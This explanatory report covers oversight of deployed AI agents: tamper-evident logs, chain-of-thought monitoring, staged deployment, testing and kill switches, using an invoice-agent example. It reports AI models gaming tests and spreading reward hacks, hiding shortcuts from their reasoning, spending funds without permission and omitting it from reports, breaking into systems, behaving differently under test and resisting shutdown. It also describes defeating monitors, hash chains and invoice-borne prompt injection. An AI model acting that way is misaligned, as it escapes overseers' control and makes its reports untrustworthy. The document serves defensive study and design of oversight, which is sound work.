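The chain begins from an agreed value, h(0). To verify the log, an auditor recomputes every hash in order and compares each result with the stored hash.

For illustration, a toy hash function could add the number in each entry to the previous hash, multiply the sum by 37 and keep the last four digits. If h(0) = 0 and the first entry contains the number 1182, then (0 + 1182) × 37 = 43,734, so h(1) is 3734.

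Suppose a fraudster gets the supplier's bank details changed, and the agent drafts a payment to the fraudster's account, ending 2716. An accomplice inside the company later edits entry 3 to show the supplier's real account, ending 3058.

| i | Entry | Stored hash | Recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetched purchase order 1182 | 3734 | 3734 |
| 2 | Fetched delivery record 507 | 6917 | 6917 |
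| 3 | Drafted payment to account 2716, edited to 3058 | 6421 | 9075 |
| 4 | Notified clerk 26 | 8539 | 6737 |

The auditor finds the first mismatch at entry 3. The chain does not keep the original text, so the company needs a separate copy to restore it.

A careful accomplice would replace the stored hash of entry 3 with 9075. Entry 4 would then fail its check, so the accomplice would replace its hash with 6737, and the log would look consistent again. To prevent this, the company has to send the latest hash, here 8539, somewhere the accomplice cannot reach, such as an outside auditor's computer. With the toy function, the accomplice could still avoid detection by changing the clerk's number in entry 4 to 7372, which brings the last hash back to 8539. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with a standard function such as SHA-256, whose hashes are 256 bits long.

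Some problems leave no trace in the chain:

- **Events never logged.** If a tool changes a supplier's record without the logging software seeing it, the chain has no gap, because there was never an entry.
- **False entries.** If a compromised component reports that it paid account 3058 when it paid 2716, the chain preserves the lie perfectly. The company can only catch it by comparing the log with another record, such as the bank statement.
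- **A deleted tail.** If the accomplice deletes entries 3 and 4, the first two still form a valid chain that ends in 6917. A copy of 8539 stored elsewhere exposes the loss. If the company stores a copy only once an hour, however, up to an hour of the newest entries can vanish unnoticed.

Tallam built a working version of tamper-evident records for agents. It detected changes as designed, and Tallam could reconstruct events in every trial. Tallam did not test it with a live agent, so the results provide little evidence of how often a real system would miss an event or receive a false one.

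### Reconstructing an action and understanding it

A complete log could prove that the agent read a particular invoice and then paid the account ending 2716. Under the Singapore principles, the log would be auditable but not legible, because it would not show why the agent made the payment.

Many models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. An auditor can look there for the reason behind an action. The agent might have written, "The supplier has changed banks, so I will use the new account." Companies increasingly keep this text in the audit record. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) warns that such audits are unsound if the text does not reflect the computation behind the action. An attacker could even write a prompt that leads the agent through sensible-looking reasoning to a conclusion the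 attacker chose.

There is good evidence that a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. For Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers slipped hints about the answer into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about one time in four, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026). *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) examined influences that did appear in the written reasoning and found that models still tended not to acknowledge their effect on the answer.

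A model's written reasoning can still help people catch misbehaviour, even when it is incomplete. Naru News describes a 2025 OpenAI experiment in which a model cheated by quitting tests early so that they appeared to pass. A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60% of the cheating, and one that also read its reasoning caught 95%. The reasoning is therefore worth keeping, though an auditor cannot treat an innocent explanation as proof that nothing was wrong.

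Training can make a model's written reasoning less useful as an audit record. When OpenAI penalised a model for reasoning about cheating, the model cheated less but did not stop, and the cheating no longer appeared in its reasoning.

Google saw a similar effect in one training run. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, write that Google unintentionally applied a penalty for shortcut-taking to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report on the model. During training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with them became 26% more common in the model's solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

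If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving. Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty could not affect the reasoning. The model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause. It was a small run that did not feed into any released model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger ones.

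Companies can avoid this mistake, and Google says it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. It is less clear whether the reasoning will stay informative even then. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models were poor at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning, which makes it harder for them to hide anything there. Cheng points to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as an exception, with strong control over its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test did not exist yet.

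By November, OpenAI was less optimistic. Its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better basic training and some design changes let models do more without writing any reasoning, and that later stages of training could give them more control over the reasoning they do write. The researchers call these abilities imperfect measures, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent. This supports an earlier warning in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several organisations, that the opportunity to read models' reasoning may be fragile.

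The trend may be partly reversible. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning carries information about its output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less informative, each for a different reason, and all three improved. But reasoning can predict an output well without revealing its cause. For example, an agent's reasoning that "the supplier has changed banks" predicts a payment to the new account, whether the agent read this in a verified letter or in a fraudster's small print.

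For an audit, it is safest to store the agent's written reasoning separately from the record of its actions and treat the reasoning as a claim to be checked. An investigator who suspects that the small print influenced the agent can test this by running the agent in a sandbox twenty times with the small print and twenty times without it. If the agent changes the bank details in eighteen of the runs with the small print and in none of the runs without it, the small print is almost certainly the cause, whatever the written reasoning contains.

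### Logs as a privacy and security risk

A detailed log contains much of what an agent reads. The invoice agent may have access to only one supplier's contract at a time, but after a year its log could contain the prices and bank details of all 200 suppliers. Anyone who can read the log then has the broad access that the company deliberately withheld from the agent. The log may also contain passwords, if a tool returned any.

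The company can reduce the risk by masking bank details and removing passwords before it stores an entry. It can let security staff see tool calls and results but require a second person's approval to open the full text, and log each time someone opens it. These measures slow investigations, and investigators may need information that was masked.

Deleting personal data from a hash chain is a problem because a lawful deletion looks the same as tampering. One solution is to keep the data in a separate store and put only its hash in the chain, so that a company can delete the data and leave the chain intact. Hashing a bank account number alone would not protect it, since someone could hash every possible number until one matched. The company should therefore add a long random value before hashing, store it with the data, and delete both together.

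### Records that nobody reads

If the agent makes 12 tool calls per invoice and handles 400 invoices a day, it produces 4,800 log entries a day. A person who spent ten seconds on each entry would need more than 13 hours to read them all. The six agencies add that agents' logs are often repetitive and loosely structured, which makes the important entries hard to find.

The summer's incidents show that keeping records is not enough. Anthropic already had transcripts of its models' break-ins but did not look for the break-ins until OpenAI disclosed its own.

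The agencies recommend combining human review with automated analysis. Software can read every entry and alert someone when, for example, an agent drafts a payment to an account that changed in the past week. Some alerts can also trigger an immediate stop. But a rule that wrongly flags 1% of entries would produce 48 false alarms a day, and staff who have dismissed a thousand false alarms in a month may well dismiss a real one. The company can tighten the rule, which would miss some fraud, or apply it only to the few tool calls that move money or change access.

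The people an agent works for can also check its actions, since they often know what it should have done. Shavit and colleagues proposed giving users a ledger of an agent's actions, which they can inspect without having to approve each step. For example, a clerk's ledger might show that the agent matched 38 invoices, flagged two and changed one supplier's bank details. The clerk could spot the bank change in seconds and would know whether the supplier had told her about it. Ordinary software should compile the ledger from the recorded tool calls, because an agent that writes its own summary can leave out the bank change.

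## Staged deployment

Staged deployment means expanding an agent's users, access or autonomy in steps, each conditional on evidence from the last. A company can use the agent's audit log as part of that evidence. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend staged deployment to limit risk until people understand an agent's limitations. They advise organisations to keep evaluating an agent after release and to use the results to decide when to expand or reduce its scope.

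### Users, reach and autonomy

A company can expand an agent's deployment by letting more people use it, giving it more access, or letting it do more on its own. New users bring requests that nobody has tested, and some of those users may be malicious. More access increases the maximum loss from a single failure. More autonomy removes a person who might have caught the failure.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* (July 2025) treats users and access as separate risks. ChatGPT agent combined a research tool with Operator, a browser-using agent that OpenAI had earlier released as a research preview. OpenAI expanded Operator's controls and added safeguards for the new risks of having a broader group of users and giving the agent a terminal in which it could run code.

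If a company expands an agent's users, data access and authority all at once, it learns less from a failure. Suppose that on one Monday an invoice agent goes from one clerk to twelve, gains access to the contract database and starts releasing payments. On Thursday it pays a supplier twice. A new clerk may have phrased a request badly, the agent may have misread a contract, or it may have been making this mistake for months while the first clerk corrected it. If the company had changed only one of these things, it would know which change to undo.

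### The invoice agent in four stages

The six agencies do not say what evidence should justify each step, so the thresholds below are only illustrations. The company receives 400 invoices a day.

1. In a test environment, the agent works through 1,500 old invoices with a simulated bank and mail server. Staff already know the right outcome for each one. The agent moves on if it settles 98% correctly, asks for help with the rest, and never tries to change bank details because an invoice told it to.
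2. At the suggestion stage, the agent reads each day's real invoices and records what it would pay. The clerk settles the same invoices without seeing its answers, which makes her work an independent check. After two weeks and 4,000 invoices, the company examines every disagreement. The agent moves on if it was right about as often as the clerk. It goes back to the test environment if it proposes paying an account that is not on file.
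3. The agent then drafts payments for the clerk to release, and the company counts how many drafts she corrects. A low count could also mean that she has stopped looking, so the company slips in a few drafts that it knows to be wrong. If she misses them, or if the agent uses access that the task did not require, the agent returns to making suggestions.
4. Finally, the agent releases payments of up to €200 by itself, but only to suppliers whose bank details have not changed for a year. The clerk checks twenty of these payments each day, chosen at random. One payment to a wrong account ends the arrangement, and so does one false or incomplete report of what the agent did.

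False reports do happen. *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a research agent that spent test cryptocurrency without authorisation and left the spending out of its report. Little was at stake, but a company that learned of such an omission would have reason to doubt the agent's earlier reports too.

Some events should move a deployment back a stage even though nothing has gone wrong. If the agent developer switches to a newer model, the company's evidence is about the old version of the agent. The company need not repeat every stage in full, and could instead rerun the 1,500 old invoices overnight and then spend a few days comparing suggestions.

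A reversal that has to wait for a meeting may come too late. The agencies recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. These restrictions prevent further bad payments, but recovering money already sent requires rollback.

A company could also grant autonomy action by action. In *AURA*, Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025) propose scoring each action from 0 to 1 on several dimensions of risk, then multiplying the weighted average by 100. In their sample scheme, software approves actions that score below 30, adds safeguards to those between 30 and 60, and refers any that score higher to a person.

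An average can hide the one risk that matters. Suppose a payment to a newly changed account scores 0.9 for security and 0.1 on each of four other dimensions, all weighted equally. The average is 0.26, so the payment scores 26 out of 100, and a company that used only this score would automatically approve a classic invoice fraud. The framework also measures how unevenly the risk is spread, and the same payment scores 64 out of 100 on that measure.

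### Testing an agent before release

Testers can check a chatbot's answer against the correct one, but an agent needs a test environment to act in. A simulated bank that always works is too easy, because a real bank can time out after accepting a payment, and an agent that tries again may pay twice. A simulated mailbox should likewise include the duplicates, half-finished threads and invoices meant for another company that real mailboxes contain. Some test tasks should be impossible, to find out whether the agent reports this or forces a result.

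Testers also have to run the same task many times, because an agent can process an invoice correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. If it fails one run in ten, a single run will usually miss the problem, while twenty runs will catch it about 88% of the time. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend sampling several responses to the same prompt to see the full range of an agent's behaviour. They also advise testers to vary the agent's autonomy, its tools, the timing of the test and whether other agents are present.

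In adversarial testing, or red teaming, people play the attacker. This is useful when testers adapt their attacks to the system's responses. For example, a tester hides an instruction in an invoice, sees how the agent or its filter responds, and rewrites the instruction until an attack works. Passing a fixed list of last year's attacks mostly shows that the developer already knew about them.

The score should cover the agent's steps as well as the result. If an agent pays the right supplier the right amount, but only after editing the purchase order to match the invoice, it still gets full marks on a test that checks only the payment. Software can check the steps against a short list of forbidden ones, such as editing an order or opening another supplier's contract. It should not require one fixed sequence, because an agent can fetch the delivery record before the purchase order without doing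 anything wrong.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent completes *n* independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If the agent's failure rate were above this bound, it would have had less than a 5% chance of recording no failures.

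After 300 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. An agent that performs 10,000 runs a day could fail 100 times a day without contradicting its test results. Lowering the bound to 0.01%, or one failure a day, takes about 30,000 clean runs. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests cannot show that.

The invoice company sees 300 invoices in less than a day. It would need 75 working days to see 30,000.

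One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so one failure in 300 runs gives a bound of about 1.6%. Developers usually respond to a failure by fixing the agent. The count should then start again, because the 299 clean runs tested the old version and the fix may have broken something else.

Small payments come first because, by the same arithmetic, they require fewer clean drafts. Suppose 120 invoices a day are for €200 or less, and the company will accept an average loss of €50 a day from wrong payments. If every payment were for the full €200, the agent would handle €24,000 a day, and the company could tolerate a failure rate of about 0.2%. Showing that the agent meets that rate would take 1,440 clean drafts, or twelve working days at the third stage. If the payments could be as large as €2,000, it would take 14,400 clean drafts, or about 120 days.

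### When the bound fails

The formula assumes that live runs resemble the test runs. Suppose 15 of 300 test invoices came from foreign suppliers. The bound for all invoices is 1%, but for foreign ones alone it is 3/15, or 20%. If the company then opens an office abroad, the 20% bound is the relevant one. Similarly, running each of ten invoices thirty times gives 300 runs, but they reveal little about an eleventh invoice.

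The bound is nearly useless against attackers, because fraudsters do not choose their invoices at random. A phrase in the small print might fool the agent every time yet never appear in 30,000 ordinary invoices. A fraudster who finds it once can use it on every company that runs the same agent. For attacks, the time skilled testers needed to succeed is more informative.

An agent may also recognise a test and behave differently, as the six agencies warn. If it does, clean test runs show only how it behaves when it detects a test, and no number of them can rule out bad behaviour the rest of the time.

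This is a strong argument for the middle stages of the invoice sequence, where the agent works on real invoices while a person still controls the money. Those stages are not a complete answer, because an agent that drafts payments for approval may recognise that a clerk will check them. The daily random checks at the fourth stage matter because the agent cannot tell in advance which payments the clerk will check.

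### Testing agents together

A company can test each of its agents thoroughly and still miss failures that appear only when the agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on such failures with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it.

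Each agent received a programming problem with a test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed. The instructions told agents not to tamper with the tests or write code aimed at particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. An honest agent submitted correct code or reported the problem, while a cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer.

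Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which software had labelled "accepted" or "rejected" based on test results. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Agents in teams also cheated without any example to copy. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of them cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of the single agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not given it.

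Catching cheats did not reliably prevent further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Adding a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from an honest teammate worked much better when they came early. After a warning about an unlabelled cheat, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the cheat had already been accepted.

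Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds where honest agents stayed silent. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The cheating did not carry over when the networks moved to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, however, each agent tackled two problems in one conversation, and 70% cheated on the second when the record for the first contained an accepted cheat, compared with 32% when that record was empty.

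Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. By the 3/n rule, 84 clean runs are still consistent with a copying rate of up to about 3.6%. Most of the experiments with groups of this size used 14 problems six times each, so the upper bound is higher if runs on the same problem tend to have similar results. Vaid also cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5. A company should not assume that choosing one developer's models solves the problem.

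All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so it is unclear how often cheating would start and spread among agents that handle invoices. But the invoice company has similar conditions, with a shared folder of case notes and software that marks an invoice as matched when the figures agree. Before it adds a second agent, the company could plant a note describing how an edited purchase order earned a "matched" label, and then see whether either agent copies the trick. Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests, because agents can tailor their work to any check they can see.

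### Claude Mythos Preview

The invoice company controls all three things it can widen, but a model developer mostly controls who gets the model and which requests the model will answer. Anthropic used these two controls one after the other.

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in its hacking ability. A programme called Project Glasswing gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence. It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much better the model was in practice at finding them.

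On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. According to the announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, safeguards send some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic thus gave more people access while limiting what they could get from the model.

The April step was based on evidence about what the model could do. For the June step, the relevant evidence is how often the safeguards let a dangerous request through and how long a determined attacker needs to get past them. Even if the safeguards are imperfect, the delay served a purpose because it gave defenders a head start. If the model was seven months ahead of the trend, that head start would have shrunk every month whether or not Anthropic released anything. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to sell a model it had already paid to train, and the dates alone are not enough to tell the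 two motives apart.

A release criterion cannot account for a failure that was recorded in testing but not noticed before release. The earliest break-in by Anthropic's models dated from April, but the company found it only when it searched its test records later that summer, after the June release.

### OpenAI's Dots

Dots are personal agents that keep working between conversations. For example, a Dot with a standing assignment to watch an internet bill could notice a price rise and look for a better deal (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September 2026, running on its GPT-6 Astra model (CBS News, *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*). At first, personal accounts required ChatGPT Pro, which starts at $100 a month. By 20 November, OpenAI was testing Dots on the $20 Plus plan (Dent,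 2026, *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents*). On 2 December, it opened them to Plus subscribers worldwide.

OpenAI's stated reasons for these steps were mostly about capacity. Chief executive Sam Altman told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that only Pro subscribers had access at first because Dots needed a lot of computing power and a limited release would help OpenAI and its users learn how people use them. OpenAI attributed the December step to better efficiency. Europe had to wait for regulatory approvals.

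Safety evidence decided which model OpenAI's Dots agent ran on. The day before the launch, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it reported the actions it had taken. An agent that fails on both can exceed its limits without its user finding out. According to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), Altman and other executives reassured users that Dots would use GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI considers much better aligned.

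The cancellation suggests that commercial timing does not decide everything. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that people expected the model to be a major improvement, especially at handling tasks without human help, which is what OpenAI was about to sell. However, OpenAI launched Dots at its annual developer conference, a week after Meta's chief executive heavily promoted a competing agent, Muse. *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (Forlini, 2026) presented the launch as a response to that competition. OpenAI is also giving enterprise customers free use until 13 January. On this evidence, test results could stop a model, while cost and competition largely determined how quickly people got access. OpenAI may also have applied safety criteria to the later steps, but it did not include them in its stated reasons.

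A subscription price also limits the number of users, which limits total harm, and it makes mass abuse more expensive. But it is an odd way to select users for safety, because people who pay $100 a month for an assistant probably connect more accounts to it than most, including work accounts. If OpenAI had chosen its first users for safety alone, it might have started with people willing to connect only a calendar.

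The December step added capabilities as well as users. Dots can now sign in to websites through a password manager, and Plus subscribers in the United States can let them make purchases, with approval. OpenAI also plans to give each Dot an email address, which could give strangers a new way to send it hidden instructions unless OpenAI restricts who can write to it. If problems increase in January, OpenAI will have to work out which of several changes caused them, although it can compare American users with others to isolate the effect of purchases.

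OpenAI also added an activity view that lets users monitor, stop and redirect a Dot's work. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) says that each Dot has its own computer, that users can set rules for it, and that a separate check takes place before it acts. However, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says that Dots are on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise. Under the 1975 principle of fail-safe defaults, they would be off until an administrator turned them on.

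### Keeping a model inside the company

A developer can also decide never to release a model to the public. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

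Limiting a model to internal use excludes criminals and careless customers, and lets specialists watch the model closely. But it restricts only who uses the model. A developer's own agents may have access to its source code, its training systems and the tools that monitor the agents, and staff in a hurry may let them work unsupervised for days. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July were in an internal evaluation at the time. Outsiders also have less chance to find faults in a model they cannot use.

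OpenAI treats internal use as a stage with its own precautions. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale after release. The company has also applied caution before internal deployment, putting its largest planned run of one kind of training on hold while smaller-scale training and testing continued.

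In all these cases, the company that decided whether to take the next step also ran the tests and stood to profit from the release. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for its decision but argues that a private company should not make it. An outside body would have less reason to interpret a borderline result generously, but it would depend on the developer for access to the model and the test records. It would also have to know that an internal model exists before it could review it. Until an outside body has the power to make these decisions, a developer could at least publish its criteria before it runs the tests, so that others can see whether it changed the threshold afterwards.

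## Kill switches, pausing and rollback

A company that finds its agent doing damage has to stop the damage and then deal with what the agent has already done. A kill switch, a mechanism outside the agent's control that ends its operation, is only one way to stop the damage. Slowing the agent, pausing it or cutting it off from some systems is often enough. Rollback, which restores the state from before the agent acted, is a separate task and usually takes much longer.

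### One interruption from start to end

Suppose the invoice agent now releases payments of up to €200 by itself, and the company still lets it edit supplier records. At 14:00 a faulty update shifts one column of the supplier database down by a row, so each supplier's number appears next to another supplier's name. The agent finds that its records don't match and starts to "correct" them. It also emails suppliers about orders that are not theirs and pays some small bills to the wrong firms. Nobody has attacked the agent, and it has permission for every tool call.

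1. Monitoring software outside the agent counts the supplier records it edits. Normally there are about two an hour.
2. At 14:03 the agent makes its tenth edit of the hour, which crosses a threshold the company has set.
3. The software slows the agent by holding its next tool call for ten seconds. Meanwhile, a second program compares the edited records with that morning's copy and finds ten suppliers with new tax numbers.
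4. The software pauses the agent by refusing to pass on any tool call, including the one it was holding. The agent's notes and unfinished work stay in place, so it could resume later.
5. An engineer isolates the agent's sandbox from the bank, the mail server and the database, and inspects it.
6. After fifteen minutes she has not found the cause, so she ends the agent's program and cuts its link to the model.
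7. She revokes the agent's credentials.
8. She stops four delivery checkers that the agent had started.
9. Staff go through the audit log and reverse what they can.

An engineer who suspected an attack would revoke the credentials first, because that blocks every copy of the program that uses them, while ending the program stops only the copy she knows about. But revocation can lag, because many systems accept a token until it expires without checking with the server that issued it. A fifteen-minute token issued at 14:02 could then work until 14:17, even if it was revoked earlier. The most important systems, such as a bank connection, can avoid this delay by checking every token with the server.

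The engineer stops the sub-agents after the agent that launched them. If she stopped the delivery checkers first, the invoice agent might treat their silence as a fault and start four more. To find all the sub-agents, she needs a record of which agent launched which. *MI9* (2025), a framework for governing agents while they run, tracks these relationships so that a decision to contain one agent takes account of the permissions other agents have inherited from it.

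### Where to set the threshold

The alarm at the tenth edit came three minutes after the fault began. An alarm at the fifth would have come in about half that time, but it would also go off more often when nothing was wrong. If edits arrive at random, at an average of two an hour, the agent will make five or more in about one hour in 19, or once every two or three working days. It will make ten or more in about one hour in 21,500. Real edits tend to come in bunches, for instance after two suppliers merge, so the company should expect more false alarms than these figures at either setting.

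The tolerable number of false alarms depends on what happens after an alarm. Suppose a needless pause costs the company €200 in delays, and a pause during a real fault saves €10,000. Pausing is worthwhile if more than about 2% of alarms are real, since 200 ÷ 10,200 is 0.0196. If the alarm alerts a person instead of triggering a pause, that person may dismiss a real one, as OpenAI's on-call staff did before the Hugging Face break-in.

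A count of edits also misses slow damage, since an agent that corrupts one record an hour would cross neither threshold. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025), a governance framework by three IBM employees, proposes comparing an agent's goals, plans and intended tool calls with its assigned task. In its example, the monitor halts a hospital agent that should summarise one patient's record but starts to query the whole database. This comparison could catch a problem before the agent acts, though an agent's written plan can be as incomplete as its written reasoning.

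Khan and colleagues propose monitoring the main agent with "guardian agents", which run alongside it and don't rely on its own reports. A guardian can apply fixed rules or use a model that has learned to spot unusual behaviour. A learned model may recognise problems that no rule covers, but it may also share the main agent's blind spots, especially if both use the same model. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that new US guidance warns against relying solely on AI to monitor and restrain AI. Chris Painter, the president of METR, which evaluates frontier models, told Congress in October that leading companies relied almost entirely on AI for this in their tests because there was too much data for people to read.

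### The containment ladder

Khan and colleagues describe a "graduated containment ladder" of responses. The mildest limits how fast the agent can make particular tool calls. More serious problems lead to a temporary pause, then to isolation from sensitive resources, and in critical cases to a kill switch from which the agent cannot recover. The framework also has restricted modes, such as read-only operation, and a quarantine for any tool or data source that may have caused the problem.

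A ladder of responses lets the company act on weak evidence. The company could slow the invoice agent to two tool calls a minute at the fifth edit and pause it at the tenth. If a clerk took five minutes to decide whether the fifth edit was a false alarm, the agent could make at most 10 more calls in that time instead of 100. If it was a false alarm, the company would lose about five minutes of the agent's work.

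The first response to a suspicious action can be too mild. Slowing an agent, for example, is a poor response to an attacker who needs only one more tool call to copy a password. The first response should therefore depend on the worst thing the agent could do before the next response takes effect. If the agent changes a supplier's address, it may be able to do very little harm in that time. If it tries to read its own credentials, the company should probably cut it off at once and investigate afterwards.

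The framework also calls for measurable guarantees. In one example, the system must halt any attempt to read a patient's record without consent within 200 milliseconds, at least 99.9% of the time. An auditor can test that target, but can't test a phrase as vague as "able to halt an agent immediately". The target also has to cover halting the agent itself, because if the system blocked only 99.9% of attempts and the agent kept trying 20 times a minute, one attempt would get through about every 50 minutes.

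Khan and colleagues do not show that anyone has met this target. They plan to measure how often containment works in time across 50 to 100 test scenarios, but they report no results. The ladder is best read as a well-organised design, and most of its rungs are familiar from ordinary computer security.

### Why the switch must sit outside the agent

The simplest way to stop an agent is to tell it to stop. But the model receives that instruction as more text, which it may misread, or ignore because of hidden instructions in a document such as an invoice. An agent whose goal is to settle every invoice may also have a reason to keep running, since it cannot finish while switched off. In tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

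A switch in the surrounding software avoids these problems because the model can act only through that software. This fails if the agent can change the program that carries out its tool calls. A coding agent with administrator rights on its own machine could edit the monitor, perhaps only to fix what looks like a bug. The switch therefore needs its own machine and credentials, and the agent must not have permission to use either. The EU's stop-button rule does not spell out this separation.

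The switch also has to stop everything that can keep the agent running. An agent that can schedule a program to run at midnight may continue after its own program has ended. One that can reach a second model service may keep running after it loses the first. This is why the engineer in the invoice example ended the program, cut the link to the model and revoked the credentials. She should also look for scheduled tasks.

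A kill switch creates a risk, because anyone who can trigger it can halt the company's payments. A competitor might send invoices designed to trigger it. The company could sensibly let many people and programs pause the agent but very few restart it, since a wrong pause usually does less harm than a wrong restart.

### Sixty tool calls

At 20 tool calls a minute, the invoice agent made 60 calls in the three minutes before the alarm. Stopping it prevented further calls but did not undo those 60. The company can sort them into actions it can reverse, actions it can only compensate for, and actions it can neither reverse nor compensate for.

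| Type | Calls | What the agent did | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | 44 | Looked things up 28 times, edited 10 supplier records, drafted 6 payments | Restore the records and delete the drafts; the lookups changed nothing |
| Compensable | 11 | Paid 5 bills to the wrong suppliers, sent 6 mistaken reminders | Ask for the money back and apologise |
| Irreversible | 5 | Emailed 5 suppliers another firm's confidential prices | Warn the firms affected; the recipients still know the prices |

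Most of the calls were harmless or easy to undo, and most of the lasting damage came from five emails. A faster kill switch would hardly have helped, because the agent made one call every three seconds and a halt within 200 milliseconds would usually come before the next call. The delay before the alarm was three minutes, 900 times as long. An alarm after 30 seconds would have limited the agent to 10 calls. Ten agents using the same faulty database would have made 600 calls in the three minutes.

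Even the reversible changes must be undone carefully. Restoring the whole database to its state at 14:00 would also erase an address correction that a clerk made at 14:02. It is better to use the audit log to find the agent's ten edits and reverse only those, starting with the latest, because a later edit may depend on an earlier one. Staff also have to find out which people or agents read the wrong records before they were fixed. If another agent used them to rank suppliers at 14:02, its ranking stays wrong even after the records are corrected.

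*Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) addressed a version of this problem for databases. It proposed splitting a long job into steps and giving each one a compensating step in advance. If the job fails partway, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order. For a payment, the compensating step might be a refund request. The method suits agents well, but an agent often chooses its steps as it goes, so the company has to attach a compensating step to each tool instead of each job. Calls to a tool without one are good candidates for human approval.

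The company can also make irreversible actions reversible by delaying them. If an outbox had held every email for five minutes, all 11 emails would still have been unsent at 14:03. If the bank connection had also held small payments until 17:00, the company could have cancelled the five wrong ones and undone everything the agent did. A five-minute delay matters for few invoices, but an agent that answers customers in a live conversation could not work this way.

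### When stopping does harm

Stopping an agent can also leave a job half finished. Suppose the agent is merging two records for the same supplier. It copies the open orders to the first record and then deletes the second. If the pause comes between those steps, each order exists twice, and the supplier may be paid twice. Databases can group such steps so that either all of them take effect or none do. This is rarely possible when the steps run across several companies' systems, so the agent needs safe stopping points instead. A pause can then take effect after the agent finishes the merge, and the company can keep an immediate halt for cases where finishing would be worse than stopping midway.

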